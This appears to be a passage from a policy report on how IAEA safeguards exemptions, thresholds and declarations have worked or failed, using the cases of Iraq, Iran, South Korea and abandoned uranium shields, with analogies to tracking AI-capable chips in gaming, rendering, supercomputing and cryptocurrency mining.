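A state sends its first declarations within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and updates them by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year. If nothing has changed, it must say so. If an update omits an earlier entry, the IAEA assumes that the entry is still valid. For example, Ruritania's combined thorium holdings fell from 24 tonnes to exactly 20, which no longer exceeds the threshold. If Ruritania had omitted the new entry, the IAEA would have continued to assume that it held 24 tonnes.

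This timetable is slower than the 30-day deadline for reporting inventory changes under ordinary safeguards. If a firm doubles its stock of unrefined uranium on 1 January, the IAEA may not learn of it until 15 May of the following year, more than 16 months later. Under the IAEA's guidelines, states should also declare holdings as of 31 December, so a factory could receive 30 tonnes in February, use it all by November and never appear in the list of holdings. If the uranium came from abroad in a large shipment, it would still appear in the import declaration.

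Under both articles, a state need not keep detailed nuclear material accounts to supply this information, although in Article 2.a.(vii) the waiver appears only in the part on exemption by use. Under the 2016 guidance, the waiver for unrefined material means that rounded figures and estimates are acceptable.

The IAEA therefore can't check these declarations the way it checks a fuel plant, where a large enough difference between the books and a physical count is evidence that something is missing. Heavy Metals' stock fell from 376 to 370 tonnes in three months, but if both figures are estimates, the 6-tonne difference may reflect ceramics production, a more accurate estimate or a loss. The IAEA can still use the declarations to see whether a country's stocks are roughly what it would expect from the country's mines, trade and industries.

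### Why the negotiators included this material

The IAEA's Secretariat, its permanent staff, proposed these declarations in a 1996 outline that Rosenthal and colleagues reproduce. The staff wanted a more complete picture of all the material in a country that could serve nuclear purposes, so they could judge whether it fitted the declared nuclear programme. Iraq's concentrate from Al Qaim had shown the need for this. The staff thought existing agreements might already entitle them to some of the information, but they asked for it under the new protocol without giving up that claim.

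The Secretariat also explained that the proposal would not change the starting point of safeguards. Governments could have read a duty to declare concentrate as a way of bringing mining and ore processing under safeguards. According to the outline, however, states would not have to measure the material, take inventories, report each change or balance their books, and inspectors would do far less with it than with material under full safeguards. By this reasoning, waiving detailed accounts helped to preserve the limits of the older agreements as well as saving work for industry.

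The IAEA's Board of Governors set up a committee in June 1996 to negotiate the text. Representatives of 61 states attended its first meetings that July and began reviewing the Secretariat's draft article by article, according to the IAEA's 1997 report to its General Conference. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory, attributes the negotiation's speed to the fairly complete draft it started from.

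The final protocol is stricter than that draft in some places and looser in others. The draft required entries only for individual locations above the paragraph 37 amounts. The committee later added the national total for smaller sites and the one-tonne floor. The draft's trade thresholds also applied only to single shipments. Under the draft, Ruritania could have left out its 16 tonnes at smaller sites and all three exports to Smalitania.

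The final text also relaxed parts of the draft. It added an exception for finished non-nuclear products to the article on unrefined material. The draft covered all waste on which the IAEA had terminated safeguards, but the final Article 2.a.(viii) covers only intermediate and high-level waste containing plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233. States must report changes in the location of this waste each year and give 180 days' notice before processing it in a way that separates elements. The annual deadline for most declarations moved from 31 March in the draft to 15 May.

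### Which places inspectors may visit

Declaring a location also opens it to inspectors. Under Article 5.a.(ii) of the protocol, a state must give the IAEA access to any location it has identified under Articles 2.a.(v) to 2.a.(viii), including a paint factory with 58 tonnes of uranium or a university with 35 grams of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA may visit such places selectively to check that there is no undeclared material or activity, even if it hasn't found an error.

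The IAEA usually gives 24 hours' written notice, stating the reasons for the visit and what inspectors intend to do. Visits take place in working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and state officials may accompany the inspectors. If the IAEA is already inspecting the nuclear site where the material is held, notice can be two hours or, in exceptional cases, less. The shorter notice could apply to the 10 grams of exempted plutonium that Ruritania keeps at one of its nuclear research sites.

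At these locations, inspectors may count items, measure and sample the material, and examine records of its quantity, origin and disposal. At ABC Casting, they could check the enrichment of the remaining metal and look for sales records that account for the missing 2,000 kilograms. The state can ask for "managed access", which lets it keep a manufacturing secret out of view, for example, as long as inspectors can still establish that nothing is undeclared.

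These rights are firmer than those the IAEA has at a factory that makes nuclear equipment outside a nuclear site. There, the agency can seek access only to resolve a question or inconsistency, and a state that cannot let inspectors in may try to satisfy the agency by other means.

Article 4 bans mechanistic or systematic checking, so the IAEA could not, for instance, send inspectors to every declared ceramics firm in rotation just to confirm the tonnages. The 1996 draft articles contained no such ban, although the Secretariat had already written in its outline that the protocol did not provide for systematic verification. A firm that understates its stock still runs some risk of a visit, but the IAEA needs a reason for choosing it other than that it is next on a list.

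The thresholds also affect where inspectors can go, because this right of access covers only locations that the state has identified. The declaration does not give names or addresses for the potteries in Ruritania's 16-tonne total. The IAEA can ask the state to clarify the entry, and if the state then names the potteries, inspectors would have a good case for access. No entry covers a pottery with 0.9 tonnes, so the IAEA cannot use this kind of request to identify it.

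Under Article 5.c, the IAEA may still ask to take environmental samples at any place it specifies, though a state that cannot provide access may offer a neighbouring location. These samples are good at detecting traces of enrichment or plutonium work. At a pottery that uses uranium glazes, they would find natural uranium, as expected, but would do little to show how many tonnes were in the storeroom.

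## Have nuclear exemptions and thresholds been abused or gone wrong?

The clearest publicly known misuse of exempted nuclear material took place in Iraq. Iran and South Korea also carried out secret work with small amounts of uranium, but their violations were mainly failures to report. The rules have also worked badly when nobody was trying to deceive the IAEA. For example, uranium shields last longer than the machines that contain them, and a protocol for countries with little nuclear material suspended the reports that would have shown how much they had.

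### Iraq's exempted reactor fuel

In the second half of the 1980s, the IAEA agreed to exempt a research-reactor fuel assembly that had originally contained 1,200 grams of uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Iraqi chemists later reprocessed it, dissolving the used fuel and separating out its plutonium. They recovered 2.3 grams, according to the IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA* (1991), an account of the fourth inspection after the Gulf War.

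The assembly was well within the limit for exemption by quantity. Under the weighting formula in paragraph 37 of the model agreement, its uranium counted as 1,200 × 5 × 0.1² = 60 grams towards Iraq's allowance of 1,000 grams. Counting the plutonium at full weight would have added only about 2 grams. Iraq also did not have to promise any particular use.

The rest of Iraq's plutonium came from fuel elements that it had made in secret from natural uranium:

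| Fuel | Time in the reactor | Plutonium separated |
|---|---|---|
| Exempted assembly | Not stated | 2.3 g |
| One secret element | 22 days, February to April 1989 | About 0.5 g |
| Two secret elements | 50 days, September 1989 to January 1990 | About 2.2 g |
| **Total** | | **About 5 g** |

Later inspections confirmed three rounds of reprocessing, which yielded a total of 5 grams of plutonium, according to the IAEA's report to the UN Security Council (1997). Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, puts the total at 6 grams. On either figure, somewhat less than half came from exempted fuel, and the total was less than a thousandth of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity.

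The secret elements took more effort to hide. Iraqi technicians irradiated them in the IRT-5000 research reactor at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors visited twice a year, and temporarily removed them so that the inspectors would not see them. They separated the plutonium in a laboratory that inspectors could not enter. In 1991 they kept two more irradiated elements from the first three inspection teams by moving them by truck. During the first inspection, the truck was inside the Tuwaitha complex and moved whenever the inspectors did. In an IAEA debate later that year, Australia's delegate called the involvement of a safeguarded facility a cause for special concern. The exempted assembly was already outside the routine accounts, so moving it into a laboratory would not have created a discrepancy in them.

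Reprocessing this assembly did not clearly break Iraq's safeguards agreement. In July 1991 Iraq gave inspectors a list of 20 items, many of them new to the IAEA. The inspectors picked out six as relevant to judging Iraq's compliance, including the plutonium from the secret elements but not the roughly 120 grams of uranium compounds left over from the exempted assembly. Paragraph 38 of the model agreement is ambiguous, so a government could argue that it was free to process exempted material separately from safeguarded material.

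Iraq had a separate duty to the Security Council, which ordered it in April 1991 to declare any material it could use in a weapon. The IAEA told Iraq on 19 April that this included separated plutonium. Iraq's declaration of 27 April still left out the exempted material, and Iraqi officials presented it only when the first inspection team pressed them in May. IAEA inspectors removed the country's separated plutonium in September.

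The threshold worked as its drafters had intended, but the IAEA had no regular way to track the assembly after exempting it. Under the Additional Protocol, Iraq would have had to declare the assembly's location and use every year, and inspectors could have asked to visit. A government willing to hide fuel from inspectors might also have lied in that declaration, but it would have had to give a location where inspectors could look for the assembly.

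Iraqi chemists also learned a good deal from a few grams of material. In August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to build a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel. According to the IAEA, the team that designed the recovery plant had practised on irradiated natural-uranium rods. The team expected to extract about 26 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in two or three months. This would contain 22.4 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Workers finished the plant in little more than three months, but Iraq had not begun processing the fuel when bombs hit the building in January 1991. Inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. The exempted assembly gave Iraqi chemists similar experience, although the IAEA's account of the team's training mentions only the natural-uranium rods.

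Exempted material was a small part of what Iraq concealed. Thorne reports that Iraq had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. Iraq said it had bought 27 tonnes from Brazil and turned one tonne of it into metal for heavy bullets. Inspectors noted that Tuwaitha's equipment for casting and machining uranium had ostensibly served an armour-piercing programme, and they judged Iraq's uranium metallurgy advanced enough for a weapons programme. Iraq did not obtain an exemption for this metal, but its explanation of the metal's use still shows a weakness of any rule based on declared use, since much of the skill needed to shape a uranium bullet also helps to shape the uranium parts of a bomb.

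### Iran's argument about quantity

In 1991 Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds from China and did not acknowledge them to the IAEA until 2003. The shipment consisted of 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which enrichment plants use as feed, and 400 kilograms each of uranium tetrafluoride and uranium dioxide. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, reported the import to the Board of Governors on 6 June 2003 and followed this in August with the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003).

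Iran argued that it had not needed to report the shipment because it came to less than one "effective kilogram". This is another unit that weights nuclear material by type. One effective kilogram of natural uranium is 10 tonnes. The uranium in the shipment, excluding the fluorine and oxygen bound to it, weighed about 1.3 tonnes, or 0.13 effective kilograms.

Paragraph 95 of the model agreement does set a threshold of one effective kilogram for advance notice of imports. The IAEA replied that Iran still had to report the material. Paragraph 34(c), which applies full accounting to imports of uranium this pure, sets no minimum weight. A state importing less than the threshold can skip the advance notice, but it must still enter the uranium in its accounts.

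Iran could probably have obtained an exemption, because 1.3 tonnes is far below the 10-tonne limit for natural uranium, but it would have had to tell the IAEA what it had and where. Iranian scientists instead converted most of the tetrafluoride to metal and used some of the hexafluoride to test centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, an undeclared workshop in Tehran. Even if the uranium had been exempt, Iran would have struggled to justify this work under paragraph 38.

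The website of the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, has a list of Iran's reporting failures. The list includes the workshop and missing design information for the laboratories that received, stored and processed the uranium from 1991. ElBaradei accepted in June 2003 that the quantities were not large, but the number of failures concerned him. The IAEA could not have detected the problem by adding up exempted material, because Iran had never put this uranium into the accounts.

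### Depleted uranium in South Korea

South Korea told the IAEA in August 2004 that some of its scientists had used lasers to enrich natural uranium in 2000, producing about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. ElBaradei's report to the IAEA Board that November also described an older experiment. In the early 1980s, scientists had irradiated about 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in a research reactor in Seoul and separated less than a gram of plutonium.

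South Korea's agreement required it to report these activities, but it had not done so. The Board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the Security Council, partly because the quantities were small and the experiments had apparently stopped.

The plutonium experiment is relevant to exemptions because it used depleted uranium, the material states most often exempt for shielding. A single industrial radiography camera can contain several times as much depleted uranium as the South Korean scientists irradiated. But this is weak evidence against exempting shields, since the scientists also needed a reactor and a laboratory for handling highly radioactive fuel. The violation was their unreported use of the uranium, which a lower exemption limit would not have prevented unless it had been close to zero.

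### Shields that outlast their machines

A portable camera for checking welds typically shields its small radioactive source with 10 to 20 kilograms of depleted uranium. The source is often iridium-192, which loses half its activity every 74 days, so the operator must replace it regularly. Older hospital machines for treating cancer use cobalt-60, with a half-life of about five years, and their shields can be much heavier. The uranium-238 in these shields has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so they don't wear out as the sources do. When a hospital replaces its machine or a radiography firm closes, the shield still works but may have no further use.

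The safeguards rules include little about shields that are no longer in use. These shields remain exempt, and even a state with an Additional Protocol arguably does not have to declare them. The IAEA's most recent record may therefore be the original exemption request, which could be decades old and give the address of a company that no longer exists.

National records can fill this gap, but they may be weakest at the same moment. Regulators pay close attention to the radioactive source because it can kill someone who handles it carelessly. Once a contractor removes the source, only a heavy, weakly radioactive block of metal remains, which a scrap dealer could mistake for lead or tungsten.

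Collecting old shields is safer, but it can bring them back into the safeguards system. A thousand radiography cameras with 15-kilogram shields contain 15 tonnes of depleted uranium. If a national waste agency stores the shields beside safeguarded uranium, it has to return them to the safeguards accounts. It then needs to know the weight and enrichment of each shield, but the labels may no longer be readable.

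The risk that exempted material will lead to a weapon is low. The more likely harms are contaminated scrap and inspectors' time spent on metal that nobody can identify. The state described a shield's use accurately when it applied for the exemption, but the rules did not require anyone to report when that use ended.

### The small quantities protocol

The 1974 protocol for states with less material than the paragraph 37 limits relied on a threshold that the IAEA could not check. The protocol suspended the initial inventory report and routine inspections, which were the main ways to find out whether a state was below the limits. The state still had to keep its material out of weapons and tell the IAEA if it no longer qualified, but the agency largely had to take its word for this.

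The old text also let states delay giving the IAEA information about new facilities. A state could start building a research reactor and not hand over the design until six months before nuclear material was due to arrive. By then the building might be nearly complete, so inspectors would have little chance to watch the construction or influence where cameras and seals could go.

The Board changed the standard text in September 2005, after ElBaradei described these weaknesses to it. The revised version restored the initial report, inspections, and the duty to tell the IAEA early about any decision to build a nuclear facility. A state with a few kilograms of uranium in a university laboratory can still avoid most of the regular paperwork, but the IAEA can check whether the country's other material is as limited as the government claims.

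The Board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one. Each government had to agree to the change in an exchange of letters with the IAEA, and some took many years. About 30 states still had the old text in 2020, when Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, renewed the agency's appeal to them. The number has since fallen. Many of the remaining governments had no nuclear programme and few officials to deal with one, so the delay did not necessarily mean they had anything to hide.

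Saudi Arabia was a more serious case. The Board approved its protocol in June 2005, three months before changing the standard text, and the agreement took effect in 2009. The country began building a small research reactor in Riyadh while the old rules still applied. It asked to end the protocol in 2024 and moved to full safeguards procedures at the end of that year. There is no public evidence that it had broken the quantity limits, but for 15 years the IAEA could not confirm this through routine inspections. During that period, in 2018, the crown prince said the country would seek a bomb if Iran developed one.

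The fault was in the reporting rules, and lower material limits would not have fixed it. A chip agreement would have the same weakness if a country could decide for itself that it had too few processors to report and never had to show its count.

### What the public record leaves out

The small number of known cases is poor evidence that abuse is rare. The model agreement requires the IAEA to protect confidential information it receives from states, and declarations under the Additional Protocol are also confidential. The IAEA's published totals cover only material under safeguards, which excludes exempted material. The IAEA does not publish, for each country, how much plutonium or depleted uranium has been exempted, how many requests it has refused, or how much exempted material has later returned to the accounts. Some national authorities release their own figures, but these do not add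 up to a global total. Outside researchers therefore cannot work out what share of exempted material has gone missing or been put to another use.

The known cases also came to light in unusual ways. South Korea disclosed its laser experiments while preparing its first declarations under the Additional Protocol. Iran acknowledged the Chinese uranium after an opposition group revealed information about other nuclear sites, which brought much closer scrutiny. In Iraq, inspectors had Security Council powers that the IAEA lacks elsewhere, and still had to press officials to produce the exempted material. Under the ordinary rules, the agency had inspected Tuwaitha twice a year without learning that chemists there had reprocessed that material.

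## Who uses AI-capable chips for games, rendering, science and mining, and how often do those chips move to AI?

Public records of chips held for non-AI work are more complete than those of exempted nuclear material, but uneven. A public list ranks the largest scientific computers twice a year, while analysts can only estimate the number of gaming cards from sales. Holders range from individuals with one processor to a national laboratory with 45,000 in one building.

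### Games: cards at home

Nvidia and AMD design nearly all the graphics cards that people buy for games. Jon Peddie Research, a market analyst, counted about 35 million cards shipped for desktop computers in 2024, more than four-fifths of them with Nvidia chips. Many more graphics chips ship in laptops. Nvidia said in January 2024 that its customers had over 100 million processors from its RTX line, which has dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices. Many of these have 8 gigabytes of memory or less, at most a tenth of what an H100 has.

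Ownership of gaming cards is very dispersed. Most households that have any own just one, and even an internet café has only a few dozen. Supply is much more concentrated, with two companies designing the chips, a handful of factories making them and perhaps a few dozen firms mounting them on cards. A government could therefore count gaming cards fairly well as they left the factory, but very poorly after that.

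People constantly use gaming cards at home for small-scale AI work. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained the image-recognition model AlexNet on two gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Training took five to six days, and the model's success persuaded much of the field to adopt graphics processors. Students and hobbyists still train models on newer gaming cards, often on the same day they use them for games.

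Moving cards to AI in bulk takes more work. After the United States restricted exports of the RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, workshops in China began rebuilding these cards for AI servers. The original card's cooler is so thick that few cards fit in one machine, so the workshops moved the processor and memory to a slimmer board with a different fan. Some later doubled the memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes. The trade was informal and its size is unknown, but it suggests that collecting gaming cards becomes worthwhile when buyers cannot get accelerators, which is also when an AI agreement would be under the most strain.

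### Consoles and cloud gaming

Sony had shipped more than 84 million PlayStation 5 consoles by September 2025. Each contains an AMD chip that combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor. Microsoft's Xbox uses a similar chip, and Nintendo's Switch 2 has one from Nvidia. Console makers allow their machines to run only software they have approved, so an owner cannot simply install an AI training program.

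The best-known case of repurposing is the Condor Cluster, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, completed in 2010 for about $2 million. It linked about 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles with 168 graphics processors. Until that year, Sony let owners install the Linux operating system on the PlayStation 3. The consoles were a cheap source of computing because Sony made much of its money on games. The laboratory used the cluster to process radar images and surveillance video, and to test brain-inspired programs for recognising text.

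The Air Force's Condor cluster, built from Sony game consoles, could perform about 500 trillion operations per second. A single H100 is now roughly twice as fast, though in a less precise number format. The Air Force bought most of the consoles new for the cluster, and none came from gamers, which weakens the case as evidence of diversion. Still, a rule that exempted consoles by product type would have missed the cluster. After Sony withdrew the Linux option in April 2010, the laboratory had trouble replacing broken consoles because those returned from repair no longer ran Linux.

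Cloud-gaming companies run games on their own servers and stream the video to players. Microsoft's service uses rack-mounted Xbox hardware, while Nvidia's GeForce Now uses data-centre graphics processors, which Nvidia has installed in groups of more than a thousand. These chips are far easier to redirect to AI than cards in homes, because they already have cooling, power and a network, and one company controls each fleet. Nvidia sells closely related processors, such as the L40, for both graphics and AI. The operators do not publish how many chips they have, and there is no well-documented case of a whole gaming site switching to AI, though a company that rents out both kinds of computing would have little reason to announce such a change.

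### Rendering: studio farms and rented cards

Rendering means computing images from a three-dimensional scene. A single film frame can take hours, so studios spread the frames over "farms" of computers. The largest farms have relied on ordinary processors (CPUs), because a complicated scene may need more memory than a graphics card has. Disney rendered *Big Hero 6* (2014) on about 55,000 CPU cores at four sites. A rule on AI-capable chips would probably not cover most of the hardware in such a farm.

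Smaller studios, architects and advertising firms more often render on graphics cards, either gaming cards or Nvidia's professional models, which are similar chips with more memory. There is no public census of these cards, but Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of the proportions. In the year to January 2025, its revenue was about $1.9 billion from professional graphics, $11.4 billion from gaming and $115 billion from data centres. These figures understate the first two groups' share of cards sold, because a data-centre accelerator costs many times more than a gaming card.

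Some owners rent out their idle cards. The Render Network, which began as a market for rendering, pays them in a cryptocurrency token for completing other people's jobs. In 2023 its members voted to open the network to machine learning as well. On such a market, a card can switch from rendering an animation frame to running an AI job within minutes. Its owner may not know what the customer is computing, and would then have to guess when declaring the card's use.

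Even the number of cards on such networks is uncertain. Io.net, a market for AI computing that has drawn on the Render Network's cards, had to respond in April 2024 to users misreporting their hardware. After it tightened its checks, active connections fell from about 600,000 to 10,000. Some of the lost connections were from genuine cards whose owners had not yet restarted their software, so the true number was between those two figures. Owners had a reason to exaggerate because the network rewarded them for taking part. Under an AI agreement, they might have a reason to under-report their cards.

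### Science: how many accelerators?

Scientific computing is the easiest of the four uses to measure. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations in precise 64-bit arithmetic, and names their owners and processors. In June 2026 the leaders were LineShine in Shenzhen; El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora at US national laboratories; and JUPITER in Germany, according to TOP500 (2026). The top ten did not change in November. Owners submit their results voluntarily, so a government can keep a machine off the list. Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026) describes these five as the only publicly verified computers that can perform more than 10¹⁸ calculations per second.

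Lockwood's *El Capitan* gives 45,056 accelerators for that system, a number partly inferred from an additional cabinet. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of large computers, lists 37,632 for Frontier. *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather model trained on Aurora, reports that Aurora has 10,624 nodes, or individual computers, with six graphics processors each. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes JUPITER and three other European machines. The last column of the table is based on peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic.

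| Machine | Location | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore, United States | 45,056 AMD MI300A | 44,000 |
| Aurora | Argonne, United States | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 29,000 |
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 23,000 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, United States | 37,632 AMD MI250X | 14,000 |
| Alps | Lugano, Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | 11,000 |
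| LUMI | Kajaani, Finland | 11,912 AMD MI250X | 4,600 |
| Leonardo | Bologna, Italy | 13,824 Nvidia A100 | 4,300 |

Together these seven have about 130,000 H100-equivalents. The world has more than 15 million, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by 翁 (2026) in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese news article on the November list. The best-known scientific machines account for less than 1 per cent of the total, while five American cloud companies controlled about 71 per cent at the end of 2025. An exemption for science would exempt a small share of the world's computing power, but each of the seven machines is a large, well-connected block of chips that would make a substantial AI cluster.

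LineShine is missing from the table because it has no accelerators. Its builders could not buy American graphics processors, so they used 304-core CPUs throughout. On a benchmark that permits less precise arithmetic, closer to what AI needs, it reached 7.92 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. LUMI, which researchers use heavily for AI, scored 2.35 × 10¹⁸ on the same benchmark. These scores do not measure performance in AI training, but a register that listed only graphics processors and AI accelerators would leave out LineShine, the fastest computer on the TOP500. It would also miss much of the rest of the list, since only 237 of the 500 systems used accelerators or similar co-processors in 2025, according to *TX-Digital Twin* (2026). That was up from 194 a year before.

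### Language models on public supercomputers

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a scientific machine training a large language model. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and two universities trained Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, on the Alps supercomputer in 2025. The main run lasted about three months, took more than 6 million GPU-hours and used up to 4,096 of Alps's 10,752 GH200 processors.

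Running all those processors for a year would give about 94 million GPU-hours, so training Apertus used only about 6 per cent of the machine's annual capacity, although it occupied up to 38 per cent of the chips at one time. If a form asked for each computer's main use over the year, an operator could truthfully answer "science" and leave out a large training run. A record of what each computer was doing on 31 December, the date on which states are supposed to count their unrefined uranium, could also miss the run.

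Alps has separate platforms for simulation, weather forecasting and machine learning, but only software separates them. Staff can move nodes between platforms by editing labels in a configuration file and restarting the setup process. They did this during the Apertus project to add processors temporarily and meet a release deadline.

The engineering was harder than the transfer. Coles and colleagues report large swings in training speed, data storage that could not keep up, and faults that appeared only when thousands of processors worked together. The centre's engineers also had to rewrite part of the model's code to get it to run. A laboratory that had never trained a large model could not expect to switch over quickly, but much of this effort is needed only once. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes continued training of the 8-billion and 70-billion-weight models on Alps, which used roughly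 2 million GPU-hours. The whole project was allocated 9 million.

Other public machines have trained language models as well:

- On Frontier, researchers trained a model on 795 billion tokens, mostly in early December 2024. They had to divide the work into 21 segments of up to 12 hours to fit the laboratory's job queue, according to *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025).
- On Aurora, *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) reports training runs with models of up to 220 billion weights. The largest used 12,288 of the machine's 127,488 "tiles", or half-processors, and kept about 90 per cent of the efficiency of a run on 384.
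- On France's Jean Zay, the 7-billion-weight model Lucie took 574,564 GPU-hours over about three months, roughly 5 per cent of the annual capacity of the machine's H100 section, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

There is less evidence for JUPITER, partly because the machine is new. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a study of how to train language models to act as agents, credits computing time on JUPITER, but also on several other European systems. The Brussels Times' *EU launches supercomputer to boost AI development* reports that the director of the Jülich centre called JUPITER the first machine in Europe that can compete internationally in training AI models.

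Public bodies openly granted the computing time for these runs, and the researchers published what they did. None of the runs diverted a machine from its permitted purpose. The runs show that the hardware and staff can do the work, but not that a government would do it in secret.

### Machines bought for both purposes

AI is more than an occasional use of these computers. Machine learning, simulation and data analysis all influenced Aurora's design from the start, according to *Aurora* (2025), an account of its architecture. El Capitan simulates the ageing of American nuclear weapons, but Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) reports that its operators also planned to use it for AI. By June 2025, more than half the computing resources used on LUMI had gone to AI-related research and innovation, according to LUMI (2025), so a classification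 by main use would have made it an AI machine.

LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, leans further toward AI. The European Union's supercomputing body signed a €387.8 million contract for it in August 2026, and it should open to users in 2027. UT HPC expects it to have ten times LUMI's capacity for AI and nearly twice its capacity for traditional work (*Estonia Secures Continued Access to World-Class Supercomputing Through Next-Generation LUMI*, 2026). In the United States, Oak Ridge opened a machine called Lux in November 2026 (Amir, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, 2026), having ordered it partly for large-scale AI training. The US Department of Energy has also announced a system for Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors, which would give it more accelerators than any machine in the table.

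Smaller centres are moving in the same direction. *Market Update* (Joseph, 2026) reports that 94.8 per cent of computing sites in a 2026 survey by the market analysts Hyperion Research were using AI or language models or planned to soon. The figure does not show how much of their computing time goes to AI, because a physics department that uses a language model to write code counts the same as one that trains its own.

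Individual projects can also be both science and AI. The US government's awards of computing time for 2026, listed by OLCF (2026), include 1,228,800 node-hours on Frontier to study how a protein on the surface of HIV moves. Another project received 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models (large AI models that others can adapt) for drug design. A third is using Aurora to design proteins from instructions in ordinary language. The first might be conventional simulation and the other two involve AI, but "medical research" would be an accurate declaration of purpose for all three.

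Most large scientific machines, then, can be called "non-AI" for only part of their time. A supercomputer may work on ocean currents in the morning and a language model in the afternoon. Nuclear exemption by use has no category for part-time use, because a shielding block is either in a shield or not. An agreement could exempt particular hours of a supercomputer's work, but someone would have to record them.

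### Mining: two kinds of machine

Bitcoin miners earn new coins by competing to solve a computational puzzle, as Ethereum miners did until 2022. The two currencies used different puzzles, and miners used different hardware for each.

A Bitcoin miner applies a function called SHA-256 twice to an 80-byte summary of a block of transactions. The result is a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the number is below a certain target, the miner wins the block; otherwise the machine changes a few digits in the summary and tries again. Manufacturers make chips with this one function wired into the silicon. SHA-256 needs only additions and simple operations on individual bits, so the chips have no circuits for the multiplications that make up most of AI training. They also have nowhere to store a model's weights, and a software update can't add the missing circuits or memory.

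The Bitcoin network passed 10²¹ attempts per second in 2025. A recent mining machine makes about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the network was equivalent to some 5 million of them. The real number of machines was probably higher, because many miners keep older, slower models. These machines add nothing to a country's capacity to train AI, so a register could leave them out without creating a reserve like Iraq's uranium from Al Qaim.

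Ethereum's designers wanted to discourage such specialised chips. To solve its puzzle, miners had to read scattered pieces of a data file that had grown to about 5 gigabytes by 2022, so their speed depended mainly on how quickly a chip could fetch data from memory. Graphics cards do this well, and although some manufacturers built dedicated Ethereum machines, most miners used the same cards as gamers. Nvidia also sold mining versions with no display socket.

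The network's speed, about 9 × 10¹⁴ attempts per second shortly before mining ended, gives a rough estimate of the number of cards. A fast gaming card made about 100 million attempts per second and an older one about 30 million, which implies between 9 and 30 million cards, minus the number that would have matched the dedicated machines' output. Owners ranged from students with one card to companies with tens of thousands in a warehouse.

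Ethereum mining ended on 15 September 2022, when the currency switched to a system in which owners of existing coins confirm transactions. No other change has released so many AI-capable chips from a non-AI use at once. Some miners moved to smaller currencies, which could not support nearly as many graphics cards. Others sold their cards second-hand, many to gamers. Nobody tracked where the cards went, so the share that moved to AI is unknown.

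Miners could not easily switch their rigs to AI. A typical rig had six or more cards, each attached to a cheap processor through a low-bandwidth connection, because mining, unlike training, moves very little data in and out of the cards. To use the cards for AI, an owner generally had to remove them and buy suitable servers and networking equipment, and many of the cards had too little memory to justify the cost.

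Hive, a Canadian mining company, was better placed to switch to AI because many of its processors were workstation and data-centre models. It told investors in 2023 that it had about 38,000 Nvidia processors from its Ethereum business, and it began moving some of them into servers to rent out for AI and other computing. This is one of the clearer cases of the same chips moving from mining to AI, though Hive could convert only part of its stock at first.

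### From mining companies to AI clouds

CoreWeave is the best-known miner to have moved into AI. It began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, when three commodities traders turned a hobby into a business mining Ethereum with Nvidia graphics processors (Fortune, 2025). It later rented processors to other companies, and in 2023 it bought Conductor, a cloud-rendering firm. CoreWeave now runs data centres for some of the largest AI developers.

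CoreWeave's S-1, the filing American firms make before going public, shows that little of this growth could have come from mining cards. The company stopped mining Ethereum in 2022, a year in which mining brought in $9.7 million, or 61 per cent of its revenue, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum*. Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025) gives total revenue of $15.8 million in 2022, $228.9 million in 2023 and $1.92 billion in 2024. By the end of 2024 CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion in debt secured on its assets, and it spent heavily on new accelerators.

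An early customer's experience also suggests that CoreWeave used new hardware for AI. The research group EleutherAI used CoreWeave to train GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion weights, on 96 Nvidia A100 data-centre accelerators. It released the model in February 2022, while CoreWeave was still mining. CoreWeave brought its relationship with Nvidia and its experience of running large numbers of graphics processors to its new business, but its mining chips were probably a minor part of what it later offered.

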